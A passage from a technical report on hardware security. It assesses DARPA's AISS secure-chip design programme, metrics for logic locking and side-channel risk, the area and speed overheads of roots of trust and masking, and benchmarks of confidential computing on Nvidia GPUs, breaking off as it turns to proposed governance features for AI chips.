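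| AES-GF (Galois-field arithmetic) | 0.2962 | 0.2877 | 0.2700 | 0.2457 |
| AES-CTR (counter mode) | 0.1881 | 0.1897 | 0.1861 | 0.1302 |

The lookup-table version leaks most when it runs alone and least when six other blocks are running. A tool that scored each circuit separately and applied those scores to the finished chip would therefore have recommended a different version. This is the paper's best evidence for estimating security at the level of the whole chip.

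These are rough figures for very small systems. Ahmed and colleagues call the noise model "very crude" and say that only extensive simulation could validate it. The figures also assume that the other blocks are busy. If an attacker can keep those blocks idle during encryption, the figures in the first column apply. An attacker who can't may collect more recordings instead. Modelling the chip in more detail would improve the estimate, but each step, from RTL to gates and from gates to layout, makes the analysis about ten times slower.

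AISS probably paid for at least part of this work, though the paper names no funder. Two of its Synopsys authors, Mike Borza and Adam Cron, also wrote public accounts of the company's role in AISS, and the defences it considers include DARPA's Asset Management Infrastructure. The last-named author is Mark Tehranipoor. According to his curriculum vitae (University of Florida, 2022), Synopsys won $48 million under AISS, and his institute would receive $8 million of it. Intel, the authors' third employer, was on neither AISS team. Ahmed and colleagues first posted the paper in December 2021 and revised it in April 2022, and its record lists it as a preprint.

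### Defences that weaken each other

A tool cannot simply score each defence separately and add up the results, because defences can affect one another. Ahmed and colleagues give an example from their own first study. The compression circuits that slow down the SAT attack belong to the chip's test equipment, which may also give malicious hardware a way to leak secrets, so the same circuit raises one security score and may lower another. Knechtel and colleagues cite another case, in which circuits that detect injected faults can make a chip easier to attack through its power use.

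Locking can also expose secret data in the circuit it protects. In *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality*, Reimann, Rezunov and colleagues (2025) applied three kinds of locking to open-source encryption circuits and found that a wrong locking key could make a circuit pass secret data to its outputs. With one chosen locking key, an attacker could expose more than 70% of the encryption key. A tool that scored the lock only by how well it hid the design would not account for this risk.

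Ordinary design software can undo a defence without anyone noticing. Knechtel and colleagues describe a way to protect a secret bit, *b*, by splitting it into three random-looking shares that give *b* only when combined. The circuit never processes all three shares together, and it mixes random bits into each calculation in a fixed order. A synthesis tool can change that order to make the circuit faster, because the final result is the same either way. The circuit may then combine the three shares before it adds the random bits, which makes its power use depend on *b*. The chip still passes every functional test. An AISS tool that gave this design a high side-channel score at RTL would be crediting it with a protection that synthesis might later remove.

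Cron and Wang wanted the later steps of the AISS flow to recognise the locks and other structures inserted earlier, so that optimisation wouldn't remove them. That makes the score more trustworthy, but it also means changing optimisation software, which engineers have spent decades refining to remove anything that doesn't affect the result.

### What a locking score can hide

A single measure of a logic lock's security can leave out a lot. A good lock should make a chip useless without the right key, so one natural measure is output corruption, the amount of error a wrong key causes. By this measure, the ideal lock flips half of the output bits. But Ahmed and colleagues note that strong corruption can also help the SAT attack. If a wrong key spoils many outputs, almost any test on a working chip will expose it, so each test rules out many keys at once.

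Designers responded with locks in which each wrong key corrupts the output for only one or a few inputs. Each test then eliminates very few keys, so the attack can take impractically long. But a chip with the wrong key works almost perfectly, which may be good enough for a pirate selling copied chips.

Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* that every locking scheme faces a trade-off between how many inputs a wrong key corrupts and how well the scheme resists a SAT attack. The trade-off is easiest to see in stripped-functionality locking, which changes a circuit so that it gives wrong answers for a chosen set of inputs and adds a second circuit that corrects them when it has the right key. If the designer protects *c* input patterns, each with *k* specified bits, a wrong key corrupts a share *c* ÷ 2^*k* of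 all inputs. When *c* is a power of two, the chance that a SAT attack succeeds within *q* tests is *q* times that share, or *q* × *c* ÷ 2^*k*, up to a maximum of one.

If *k* = 20 and one pattern is protected, a wrong key fails on about one input in a million, and an attacker who makes 1,000 tests has a 0.1% chance of finding the right key. With 1,024 protected patterns, a wrong key fails on about one input in a thousand, but the attacker's chance with 1,000 tests rises to 98%. A longer key doesn't solve the problem, because it lowers the error rate along with the attacker's chances.

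Liu and colleagues tried to get around this trade-off by considering the software that the chip runs. Their scheme makes errors more likely on the inputs that matter most to the application, so that a low overall error rate still does real damage. They tested the older locks on a simulated 80386 processor and found no setting that both resisted the SAT attack and seriously disrupted programs. Machine-learning programs were a particular concern because they can tolerate many small errors. The new scheme did better, but its benefit depends on knowing in advance what the chip will run, which a general security score can't include.

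Besides using a SAT attack, an attacker may find the locking circuit in the netlist and remove it, or settle for a key that is nearly right. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) therefore gives a lock four separate ratings, for output corruption and for resistance to exact key recovery, approximate key recovery and removal. A tool that averaged the four would give a respectable score to a lock that was excellent on three and worthless on the fourth, even though an attacker could exploit that weakness.

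Two papers from 2026 support keeping the ratings separate. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* observes that locks which confine their errors to a few inputs leave recognisable structures in the netlist, which attackers can use to extract the key without testing a working chip. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* argues that no single metric can assess locking reliably. It also warns against treating a solver's failure to finish as proof of security, whereas Ahmed and colleagues had described a timeout as the result an ideal design should produce. Evaluation at RTL, the level at which AISS tools were supposed to make their choice, can also overestimate security because later design steps change the circuit.

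The score also depends on the attacker. Ankur Srivastava, who co-wrote the proof about locking and led the tests of AISS's defences against malicious hardware, distinguishes three attackers in *Verification and Validation for Hardware Security Constructs* (2024). The first has only the locked netlist, the second also has a library of similar designs, and the third has a working chip. Researchers have mostly studied the third, because the SAT attack requires a working chip. A foundry making a military chip that never goes on sale may be in one of the first two positions. A lock that fails against the SAT attack could still be worth having against such a foundry, or in a cheap product whose attackers have few resources.

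His AISS tests show the same dependence for malicious hardware. His group hid Trojans in a multiplier of about 10,000 gates and varied the length of the trigger, the pattern that sets the Trojan off. A million random tests set off the Trojan ten times when the trigger length was 16. Neither those tests nor 10,000 aimed at rarely used values set off any Trojan with a trigger length of 24 or more. Chance alone would give nearly the same result if the length is in bits, since a random test hits a 16-bit pattern once in about 65,000 tries and a 24-bit pattern once in about 17 million. So a chip checked with these tests would get a fair score against a careless saboteur but a score near zero against one who added eight bits to the trigger.

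### Are rough scores still useful?

Defenders of these scores reply that designers have to choose anyway, and that without a number for security, a tool will optimise power, speed and area and ignore security. An inaccurate estimate can still rank the candidate designs correctly. Knechtel and colleagues add that design tools already rely on heuristics and trade-offs for everything else. They want the tools to report the remaining risks clearly, but don't expect them to guarantee security.

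In *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation*, Koblah, Acharya and colleagues (2022) propose learning security from data because engineers often can't describe it with equations. Researchers have already trained models to predict how long a SAT attack will take. The survey also cites a rule of thumb that a fault costs ten times as much to fix with each stage of design and manufacture. If that is even roughly right, a poor estimate at RTL may be more useful than a precise measurement of finished silicon.

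The reply works if the errors are similar for all candidates, but the AES figures show that they may not be. Scores for the separate circuits differed from the results for the finished chip by varying amounts, enough to reverse the ranking. A learned model also covers only the attacks in its training data. It can predict how well a design will resist the SAT attack, but not how well it will resist a method invented after the chip has gone on sale.

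Rough scores are better for rejecting bad designs than for choosing between good ones. A tool could vary each security score within its likely error and show which designs stay near the top. In the car-door example, A would win with Leef's weights however secure B turned out to be, so there would be no need for a better estimate of B's security. With a security weight of 12, the tool should report a tie between B and C and leave the choice to the designer. Leef's plan allowed for this by presenting several architectures to the user.

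The designer still needs to know what the scores mean, especially when they come from different suppliers. In 2020, Cron and Wang called for industry standards to define security levels and how to measure them. In 2024, Srivastava still saw "a huge dearth of sound hardware security metrics".

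## What did AISS achieve?

A researcher who worked on AISS reports that the project built and demonstrated a complete SoC with several of the planned defences. It is unclear whether the tools could produce such a design in a week, or more cheaply than before. In January 2026 DARPA's programme page still described only what AISS "aims" and "seeks" to do, and gave no results or end date. The teams may have given DARPA unpublished results, so the lack of published ones doesn't show that the programme failed.

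### Did the programme run its course?

Counting from the start of research in mid-May 2020, the three planned phases should have ended in August 2021, February 2023 and May 2024.

The dated sources are consistent with the parts of this schedule they cover. DARPA's *2021 Summit Agenda* lists a talk, "Holistic Semiconductor Security", by Leef and Synopsys's Deirdre Hanford on 20 October 2021. Synopsys's *Cloud native EDA tools & pre-optimized hardware platforms* advertised Hanford's video as a look at "innovations accomplished during phase one" and at the plans for phase two, but didn't name any innovations. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security*, a 2022 tutorial, mentions that DARPA was then funding AISS.

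In an interview that Synopsys dates to September 2022, Hanford says the team is "now working full speed ahead". But Land introduces the choice of Synopsys as recent news, so the interview may well be from 2020, which would make it less useful here.

The evidence for when AISS ended is weaker. DARPA's *ERI Programs*, an undated list, includes AISS under active programmes, separately from archived ones. HigherGov's *Electronics Technology*, a commercial site's summary of the DARPA budget line that covers this kind of research, names more than forty programmes for the 2026 request. These include three others from DARPA's list but not AISS. AISS had probably finished by then, but the summary covers only "key" programmes and could have left out a small one that was still running.

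### The money

DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), its research budget request for fiscal year 2020, came out the month AISS launched but doesn't name the programme. Under "Beyond Scaling - Design", it lists two tasks for 2020 that match the AISS plan. One was to define security levels and metrics and set up security infrastructure on and off the chip. The other was to choose demonstration platforms and develop interface standards for a secure design flow.

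DARPA requested $40 million under that heading, up from $33 million the year before. The request also covered automatic layout software, open-source circuit blocks and tools for emulating hardware, so the share that went to AISS is unknown.

The planned total of $75 million averages just under $19 million a year. EE Times' *DARPA Marries IC Security with System-Level Synthesis* (2020), based on an interview with Leef, also gives the $75 million figure. The blog arduinoa2z reposted the article in full as *A Marriage of IC Security with System-Level Synthesis* (2020). If all three figures cover the same work, Synopsys's $48 million and Maryland's $4.96 million would leave about $22 million for Northrop Grumman's team and everything else.

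The later totals also don't show what DARPA actually spent on AISS each year. According to HigherGov, the wider budget line grew from $310 million in 2020 to $511 million in 2024. AISS at its planned cost would have been less than 4% of the line's spending over those five years, too little to show up in the trend. The line's 2026 request is zero, apparently because DARPA was moving the work to other budget lines.

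### The security engines

By July 2021, near the planned end of phase one, Leef could show block diagrams of three engines, but his slides give no area, power use or test result for any of them.

The account of a finished SoC comes from *Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon*, an undated web page by a postdoctoral researcher on the project. It lists four outcomes:

- a proof-of-concept SoC, with hardware and firmware for a PUF, logic locking and watermarks in IP blocks
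- a standard "wrapper" for connecting IP blocks that have different security needs
- a secure boot method that supplies critical assets, such as keys, when the chip starts
- a language for describing a chip's security requirements at the user's level

The last three deal with practical obstacles to automation. Without a standard wrapper, an engineer might have to write new logic for each block so it could receive its unlocking key from the engine. The language matters because the weights in Leef's cost function represent only how much the designer cares about each kind of attack, not which data on the chip are secret or which blocks may read them.

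The three defences in the SoC mostly address copying, counterfeiting and reverse engineering. The researcher lists no side-channel protection or run-time monitor, so the list doesn't show that one engine could handle all four kinds of attack, as DARPA planned.

The page also doesn't give the SoC's size. Its phrase "developed and demonstrated" could mean that the team simulated the SoC, manufactured it or ran it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like a new design. A simulation can show that a locked block starts working when it gets the right key. An FPGA can run the firmware at a useful speed, but its area and power use are a poor guide to those of a custom chip. Only manufactured chips can show how reliably a PUF works in its intended silicon, or how many power recordings an attacker needs to find a key.

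DARPA was more specific about SSITH (System Security Integrated Through Hardware and firmware), a related programme that defends hardware against attacks through software. In its 2020 budget request, DARPA planned to put the SSITH designs on FPGAs and have an independent team attack them. DARPA's October 2021 summit included a session on a SSITH demonstration for cars.

AISS had its own researchers at Maryland to test attacks, but Srivastava's group ran its Trojan tests on a multiplier, so the results don't show how well a complete AISS engine resisted attack.

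The two engine teams also depended on each other. Synopsys said in its press release that it would contribute tools and IP to Northrop Grumman's team and get the Asset Management Infrastructure in return. So DARPA's two attempts at the same goal weren't fully independent, and a serious fault in the shared tools could have affected both.

### The automated flow and the one-week target

Synopsys planned to run the whole design environment in the cloud, including the design tools and the library of IP blocks. Hanford told Land that fine-grained access controls would help prove where each input had come from and trace every change to it. This tracking could expose a malicious block before manufacture, which a circuit on the finished chip can't do. Boeing was to supply an aerospace reference design for testing the new methods. Hanford describes the cloud environment and Boeing's part as work under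 way and gives no test results.

After fourteen months of research, automatic selection of an architecture was at an early stage, and Leef still listed the estimators for power and security as work to do. The four outcomes on the researcher's page include no optimiser or estimator, although other members of the teams may have built them.

Neither DARPA's programme page nor the researcher's list gives a design time to compare with the target of a week instead of a year. A convincing test would have two teams start from the same architecture, one with the AISS tools and one without, and time both until they had RTL of the same quality. The baseline matters because the 12 to 18 months that DARPA's launch statement implied for a secure chip covered the whole design, not just the work up to RTL.

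Verification would have been the hardest part to fit into a week. Leef's slides give the speed of a fully detailed SoC simulation as under 10 clock cycles per second. At that speed, a week of simulation covers at most about six million cycles, or six milliseconds of operation for a chip running at one gigahertz. Dedicated emulation hardware, at the slides' figure of 1.5 million cycles per second, would cover about fifteen minutes. Engineers can run many simulations in parallel, and already verified blocks need less checking. But a one-week flow still has to rely heavily on those earlier checks, which can miss a security hole in the connections between sound blocks.

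AISS was also part of a larger plan to automate chip design. Another DARPA programme, IDEA (Intelligent Design of Electronic Assets), was meant to complete the physical layout within 24 hours with no human involved, according to DARPA's list. If both had worked, a small team could have gone from an architecture to a layout in little more than a week.

### Lower cost

DARPA also wanted to make secure chips cheaper to design, but its programme page doesn't report any savings. The researcher's page describes meeting limits on power, performance and area as "crucial" for secure designs, but it doesn't show how close the proof-of-concept SoC came to those limits or give figures for engineering hours.

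A shorter design time wouldn't necessarily make secure chips cheaper, because a quickly designed circuit may be larger or slower than one that engineers have tuned by hand. DARPA seems to have accepted such a penalty in its layout work. In the 2020 budget request, it set a target for fully automatic layout software of "50% power, performance and area" compared with the best conventional methods, which presumably means results about half as good. A company making a few thousand chips might accept that in return for a smaller engineering bill, but for a company making millions, the extra silicon could cost far more than the engineers. DARPA set no comparable target for the security work in that request, so how large a penalty it would have tolerated for AISS is unknown.

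### Features in commercial tools

DARPA had hoped that AISS features would appear in commercial tools before the programme ended. Leef told EE Times that the results would come out "incrementally", which would have let chip companies use the early ones while research continued.

AISS was well placed to turn its research into products. Leef complained in his slides that DARPA's research teams often rely on cheap, low-quality tools and IP, which makes their work harder to commercialise. Synopsys, a leading maker of design tools, ran the main AISS team and could have added new features to software it already sold. Borza expected the work to lead to Synopsys products for customers outside defence as well.

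According to the 2020 announcements, though, companies were contributing existing products to AISS. Borza wrote that Synopsys's DesignWare security blocks would serve as the root of trust. In the Synopsys press release, Arm's John Goodenough pointed to Corstone and CryptoIsland, two of Arm's existing families of security IP. UltraSoC, which Siemens later bought, contributed its existing chip-monitoring technology.

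This makes AISS's results hard to trace. A newer Synopsys or Arm product with a root of trust isn't by itself evidence of AISS's influence, because both companies had security products before they joined. Synopsys's current AI agents that write RTL probably owe more to language models than to AISS, which was designed around searching combinations of ready-made blocks. A vendor would have to say which feature came from AISS, and announcements made at the start of the research were too early to include that. DARPA doesn't name a product on its programme page.

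It doesn't mention the Asset Management Infrastructure either. That service could be useful only if someone kept it running after the research funding ended, because a chip in an aircraft may need its keys and records for decades. The four-year programme was also too short to test the service over a chip's normal working life.

### How large were the designs?

In the article that arduinoa2z reposted, Leef expected designers to be able to build security into complete devices of "up to several hundreds of thousands of gates". The article also mentions a consumer device of 200,000 gates, which would not need the protections of a guided missile. Leef's slides list a 2020 Nvidia graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains AI models, as having 54 billion transistors.

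A simple two-input gate has four transistors, which allows a rough comparison between gate counts and transistor counts. The table uses 500,000 for "several hundreds of thousands."

| Design | Gates | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest circuit in Ahmed and colleagues' locking tests | 5,628 | about 23,000 |
| Multiplier in Srivastava's Trojan tests | about 10,000 | about 40,000 |
| Small consumer device | 200,000 | about 800,000 |
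| Upper end of AISS's intended range | about 500,000 | about 2 million |
| Nvidia graphics processor, 2020 | not given | 54 billion |

The Nvidia chip has about 27,000 times as many transistors as the largest device AISS was meant to cover. Two million transistors falls between the counts Leef gives for Intel's 486 processor of 1989 (1.29 million) and its Pentium of 1993 (3.1 million). Transistor counts in AI chips have grown since 2020, so the gap is now wider.

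The comparison exaggerates the difference in design work. Gate counts usually exclude memory, which takes up many of the transistors on a large processor. An AI chip also repeats the same circuits many times, and engineers can design them once and reuse them. The AISS tools were meant to work with whole blocks rather than individual gates, so the number of different blocks and settings would affect the search more than the transistor count would.

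The gap matters most for the automated flow. A tool would have to predict how a security block behaves next to thousands of other circuits that share its power supply, and engineers would have to verify the result on a design far beyond the range Leef described. The security engine is less of a problem, because a chip needs roughly the same circuits to store a key or sign a message whether it controls a car window or trains a language model. A larger chip does need more circuits for firewalls and monitors, since it has more connections to guard and more activity to watch.

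## How much area, power and speed do security blocks take?

Engineers usually report a security block's overhead as a percentage of the circuit or chip that contains it, so the figure depends heavily on which circuit or chip they use. A 1 mm² block takes up 10% of a 10 mm² chip but only 0.125% of an 800 mm² chip, roughly the size of a large AI processor. Applying the 10% figure to the larger chip would overestimate the block's area by a factor of 80.

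Applying a percentage overhead from one chip to another is most misleading for blocks of fixed size, such as the circuits that hold keys and sign messages. Percentages carry over better for memory encryption, which has to grow with the rate at which a chip moves data, and for locks spread through a chip's logic, which grow with the amount of logic. Even for these defences, the same percentage of a larger chip is a lot more silicon.

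### A complete root of trust

Two open-source roots of trust offer a guide to the size of an AISS engine. OpenTitan, managed by the non-profit company lowRISC, has a small processor, its own memory and accelerators for encryption, hashing and public-key arithmetic. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) describes the layout of a chip that combines OpenTitan with an application processor on GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process. OpenTitan takes up 1.7 mm² of the chip's 7.28 mm², or 23%, though the paper gives the share as about 30%. These figures are for an older version of OpenTitan, on a much coarser process than AI chips use.

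Cryptography accounted for a fairly small part of the area. The controller for OpenTitan's emulated flash memory took about 35%, even after the researchers cut the memory to 64 KB. The public-key accelerator took 11%, and the AES and hash accelerators took at most 3.9% each. Ciani and colleagues considered OpenTitan too large for small chips unless designers shrink the memory further or drop the public-key accelerator and run that arithmetic more slowly in software. On an 800 mm² chip, the same 1.7 mm² would take up 0.2% of the area.

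Caliptra is closer to what an AI chip would need. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project in 2022 to give data-centre chips a common root of trust. In the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete subsystem. About 62% belong to the cryptographic accelerators and the circuits that store and move keys. The rest make up the processor cores, the interfaces to the main chip and the recovery functions.

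That is more than three times as many gates as the largest device Leef expected AISS to secure. At four transistors per gate, it comes to about 6.6 million transistors, or 0.012% of the 54 billion in the Nvidia processor on his slides.

The gate count apparently leaves out memory, so it doesn't convert directly into an area. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* cites an engineer who put the area at "well under 1mm2" on a 7-nanometre-class process. The engineer was describing a simpler version that left functions such as recovery to other parts of the system. Caliptra has since gained recovery functions and post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers), but current AI chips use denser processes. One square millimetre is probably a fair allowance for a root of trust on such a chip.

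### What side-channel protection adds

The usual defence against side-channel attacks is masking, which splits a secret into random-looking shares. With two shares, the registers and data paths roughly double in width. Steps that combine values from both shares also need extra circuits and fresh random bits.

Masking makes encryption take more than four times as long in OpenTitan's encryption circuit. According to OpenTitan's *AES HWIP Technical Specification*, the unmasked version encrypts 16 bytes in 12 to 16 clock cycles, depending on key length, while the masked version takes 56 to 72.

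The effect of masking on area is harder to determine. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* gives about 136,000 gate equivalents for the whole masked unit on a 110-nanometre process, where one gate equivalent is the area of a simple two-input gate. It gives 12,000 to 22,000 for an unmasked core, but comparing the two exaggerates the area that masking adds, because the core handles only 128-bit keys while the full unit handles longer keys and has more operating modes. An older paper, *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS*, reports that conventional masking more than doubles the area of the S-boxes, the byte-substitution circuits inside AES.

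Caliptra's post-quantum accelerator, Adams Bridge, allows a cleaner comparison. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives the size, with and without protection, of a version that creates and checks signatures on a 5-nanometre process.

| | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.0146 mm² | 0.0921 mm² | 6.3 times |
| Memory | 0.0220 mm² | 0.0220 mm² | none |
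| Total area | 0.0366 mm² | 0.114 mm² | 3.1 times |
| Cycles to create a key | 15,600 | 15,600 | none |
| Cycles to sign (average) | 106,400 | 146,800 | +38% |
| Cycles to verify | 18,800 | 18,800 | none |

The protection increases the logic area sixfold but adds no memory, so the whole block roughly triples in size. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) gives an overhead of "about 6×", which matches the figure for logic alone. The added area is still less than 0.08 mm², or about 0.01% of an 800 mm² chip.

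The loss of speed is also small in practice. At 600 MHz, a protected signature takes about a quarter of a millisecond on average. A chip that signed one message every second would use the block about 0.02% of the time, so its average power use should be low.

This protection is only partial. Adams Bridge masks some operations and, for others, shuffles the order in which it processes the numbers. According to CHIPS Alliance, masking the number-theoretic transform, a central step in these algorithms, takes at least four times the area and adds four times the delay, so the designers masked only part of it. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) quotes the designers' remark that "leakage naturally emerges in the unmasked layers" and cites other researchers who found a side-channel weakness in one of the arithmetic circuits.

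The designers, Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026), are more positive. In *Adams Bridge Accelerator*, they tested the block with up to a million power recordings and found that it had eliminated the simplest kind of leakage "in critical datapaths". Both accounts can be right, because the test result covers only those paths. A fully masked version would certainly be larger than 0.114 mm².

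Better designs can also reduce area. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh masked one arithmetic step of Caliptra's signature algorithm using 86.7% fewer FPGA lookup tables, the small memories used in place of gates. A newer version of Adams Bridge handles key exchange as well as signatures. The edition of CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* for that version lists an area of 0.1096 mm² with protection, slightly less than the signature-only version.

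Area is more reliable than gate count for such comparisons. The paper on partial masking gives Adams Bridge about 1.17 million gate equivalents, but Bryankel's figures leave only about 1.02 million gates for all of Caliptra's cryptography and key handling. The two counts must use different methods or cover different versions.

### The same addition against four baselines

OpenTitan runs post-quantum algorithms as software on its public-key accelerator, which needs changes to handle them. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography* estimates these changes will add about 604,000 gate equivalents on an open 45-nanometre process, making the accelerator 99% larger. Extra memory accounts for 80% of the growth. New instructions that process eight numbers at once take only 23,000 gate equivalents but lower the accelerator's top clock speed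 by 13%, from 666 to 580 MHz in a test on another open process.

The accelerator took up 11% of OpenTitan's area in the 2024 layout, or about 0.19 mm². The table shows how much area would be added if the accelerator also doubled in size in that layout, as a share of four totals.

| Compared with | Area | Share added |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key accelerator | 0.19 mm² | 99% |
| Whole of OpenTitan | 1.7 mm² | 11% |
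| Ciani and colleagues' chip | 7.28 mm² | 2.5% |
| Large AI chip | 800 mm² | 0.02% |

lowRISC also compares masking in software with masking in hardware. With software alone, a protected signature would take about 100 times as long as an unprotected one. A special circuit for the slowest masking steps should cut the penalty to below 30%, for an estimated 57,000 gate equivalents. Engineers were still writing the circuit's RTL when lowRISC published these figures, so they are forecasts. A designer who looked only at area would leave this circuit out, and would then have to choose between very slow signatures and unprotected ones.

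A chip's start-up deadline limits how slow its cryptography can be. A chip on a PCIe card, the usual form of add-in card for a server, has to finish its secure start-up within 120 milliseconds of power-on. Checking one post-quantum signature takes OpenTitan about 300,000 cycles, or 3 milliseconds at 100 MHz, and a start-up normally involves two such checks. This time is also fixed, regardless of how much work the chip does afterwards.

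### Identity, locks and protected memory

The number of cells a physical unclonable function needs depends on the length of the identity it produces, not on the size of the chip. If it uses ten six-transistor memory cells for each bit of a 256-bit identity, to allow for errors, the cells take about 15,000 transistors, and the error-correction circuit adds more. The cells would be under 1% of a device with two million transistors and a negligible share of one with billions. But an engine like CITADEL, which collects responses from several blocks, would need more cells on a chip with more blocks.

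Logic locking can add a fixed number of gates or a number proportional to the size of the chip. A lock with 128 simple key gates would add 60% to the gate count of the smallest circuit in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, which had 212 gates, and 2.3% to that of the largest, which had 5,628. If the designer of a large chip locks only one important block, the lock still adds just 128 gates plus storage for the key. Putting a key gate among every hundred ordinary gates instead adds about 1% to the logic of any chip. Key gates also add a short delay, so if one is on the slowest path through a circuit, the whole circuit may have to run at a lower clock speed.

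The circuitry needed for memory encryption grows with data traffic. The chip encrypts everything it writes to its external memory and decrypts everything it reads back, so an attacker who taps the wires can't read the data. Suppose an AI chip exchanges 8 terabytes a second with its memory. At one gigahertz, OpenTitan's unmasked AES circuit processes about one gigabyte a second with a 256-bit key, so the chip would need 8,000 copies to keep up, or 36,000 copies of the masked circuit.

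For this job, designers would use a pipelined circuit rather than such a compact one. A pipelined circuit has separate hardware for each round of the cipher and can accept a new 16-byte block on every cycle, so 500 copies would be enough. Each copy would be much larger, though, and a chip with twice the memory traffic would still need twice as many. Checking that nobody has altered the data takes extra memory. A design that stores an 8-byte check value for every 64 bytes of data uses 12.5% more.

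Processors with built-in memory protection have both kinds of overhead. CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, limits which memory a program can reach through each of its pointers (the addresses software uses to find data). The processor checks these limits on every access, which stops many attacks that read or write past the end of a data buffer. DARPA paid for some of the work on CHERI through its SSITH programme.

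The checking circuits add a fixed overhead to each processor core. But on a 64-bit processor, a CHERI pointer takes 128 bits instead of 64, and every 128 bits of memory need an extra bit to mark whether they hold a valid pointer. These extra bits add 0.8% to the memory, or 4 GB on a server with 512 GB. The larger pointers slow programs that use many of them, because those programs have to move more data. Programs that mainly process large arrays of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, should slow down much less, because the arrays contain hardly any pointers.

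### Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

Confidential computing lets customers run an AI model on somebody else's machine without letting the operator read their data. The CPU isolates the customer's virtual machine and encrypts its memory, and Nvidia's GPUs encrypt the data they exchange with the CPU and with each other. The owner can turn the feature on or off, but the circuits take up the same silicon either way, so the benchmarks measure lost speed.

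*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low overhead figures, but they also report some very poor results.

Computation itself hardly slowed down. The feature also reserved 700 MB of memory on each GPU, or 0.4% of the usable 183 GB. The encrypted paths that Asad and Grunseid measured do not include the GPU's own memory, so their result does not show the overhead of memory encryption.

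Nearly all the loss on a single GPU came from moving commands and data between the CPU and the GPU. Each command to start a piece of work took about 12 microseconds longer because the two chips encrypt the channel between them. A language model may need about 185 of these commands for each step in which it produces new tokens (words or parts of words), which adds more than two milliseconds per step. In one test, the serving program vLLM produced 1,179 tokens a second instead of 1,772, a loss of a third. In a synthetic test, Asad and Grunseid cut the slowdown from 141% to 4% by bundling all the commands for a step into one.

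Copying data to the GPU also slowed from 51.6 gigabytes a second to 3.5. At those rates, filling a B200's memory would take 52 seconds instead of less than 4. Operators who keep swapping models will notice the delay, but it will barely affect those who load a model once and run it for days.

Serving programs normally copy each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. With confidential computing on, unmodified SGLang made the GPU wait for every copy. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removed most of the resulting slowdown, although Asad and Grunseid tested it on a different model.

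Encrypting the links between GPUs causes a separate slowdown that software can't fully remove. Bandwidth over these links fell by 11–18%, depending on the method of transfer. When GPUs add up their partial results, the paper reports a loss of 10%, but its own figures show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, which is 16%. The effect on a whole job depends on how much of its time the GPUs spend waiting for data from each other.

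| Job on B200 GPUs | GPUs | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 1 | 34–39% fewer tokens a second |
| Serving Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which never overlaps copying and computing | 1 | 1.7–2.8% fewer |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, ten combinations of input and output length | 1 | median 1.2% fewer, worst 6.5% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% fewer |
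| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 8 | 2.8–3.6% fewer |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 8 | 14.4% fewer |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time per step |
| Training a model of about 43 billion parameters, divided into "experts" | 8 | 11% more time per step |

The slowdown is greater for short answers because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. In training, the GPUs exchange a lot of data throughout. The paper's summary gives a 10–13% slowdown for training, but this excludes the 8-bit run, which slowed down more because 8-bit arithmetic is faster and communication therefore takes up a larger share of each step.

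Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that confidential computing doesn't increase energy use holds for the well-configured jobs. They reason that a GPU draws less power while it waits for data. But in the worst case for unmodified SGLang, each token took about 29% more energy, because power fell from 687 to 543 watts while output fell by a much larger percentage.

Tests on Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs found larger slowdowns than the best B200 results. On a single H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured delays about 21% longer for Mistral-7B and 27–30% longer for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures don't contradict the B200 tests, which measured throughput rather than delay, but they suggest that an operator shouldn't count on losing only 1–3%. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested an H200, found that the slowdown shrank as the GPU handled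 more requests at once and longer inputs. This is consistent with part of the overhead being fixed for each step.

All the B200 tests ran on a single server, while large training runs use thousands of GPUs in many servers. Network cards can normally read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential computing blocks this on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, so data has to go through the CPUs at both ends, which is slower. They didn't measure how much slower. Since communication caused all of the loss in their training runs, the loss in a large cluster could be well above 11–24%.

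## Which governance features are proposed for AI chips, and what hardware do they need?

A governance feature lets someone other than a chip's owner check or limit what the owner does with the chip. Two reports from January 2024 set out many of the ideas now under discussion. One of them, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating without valid firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence.

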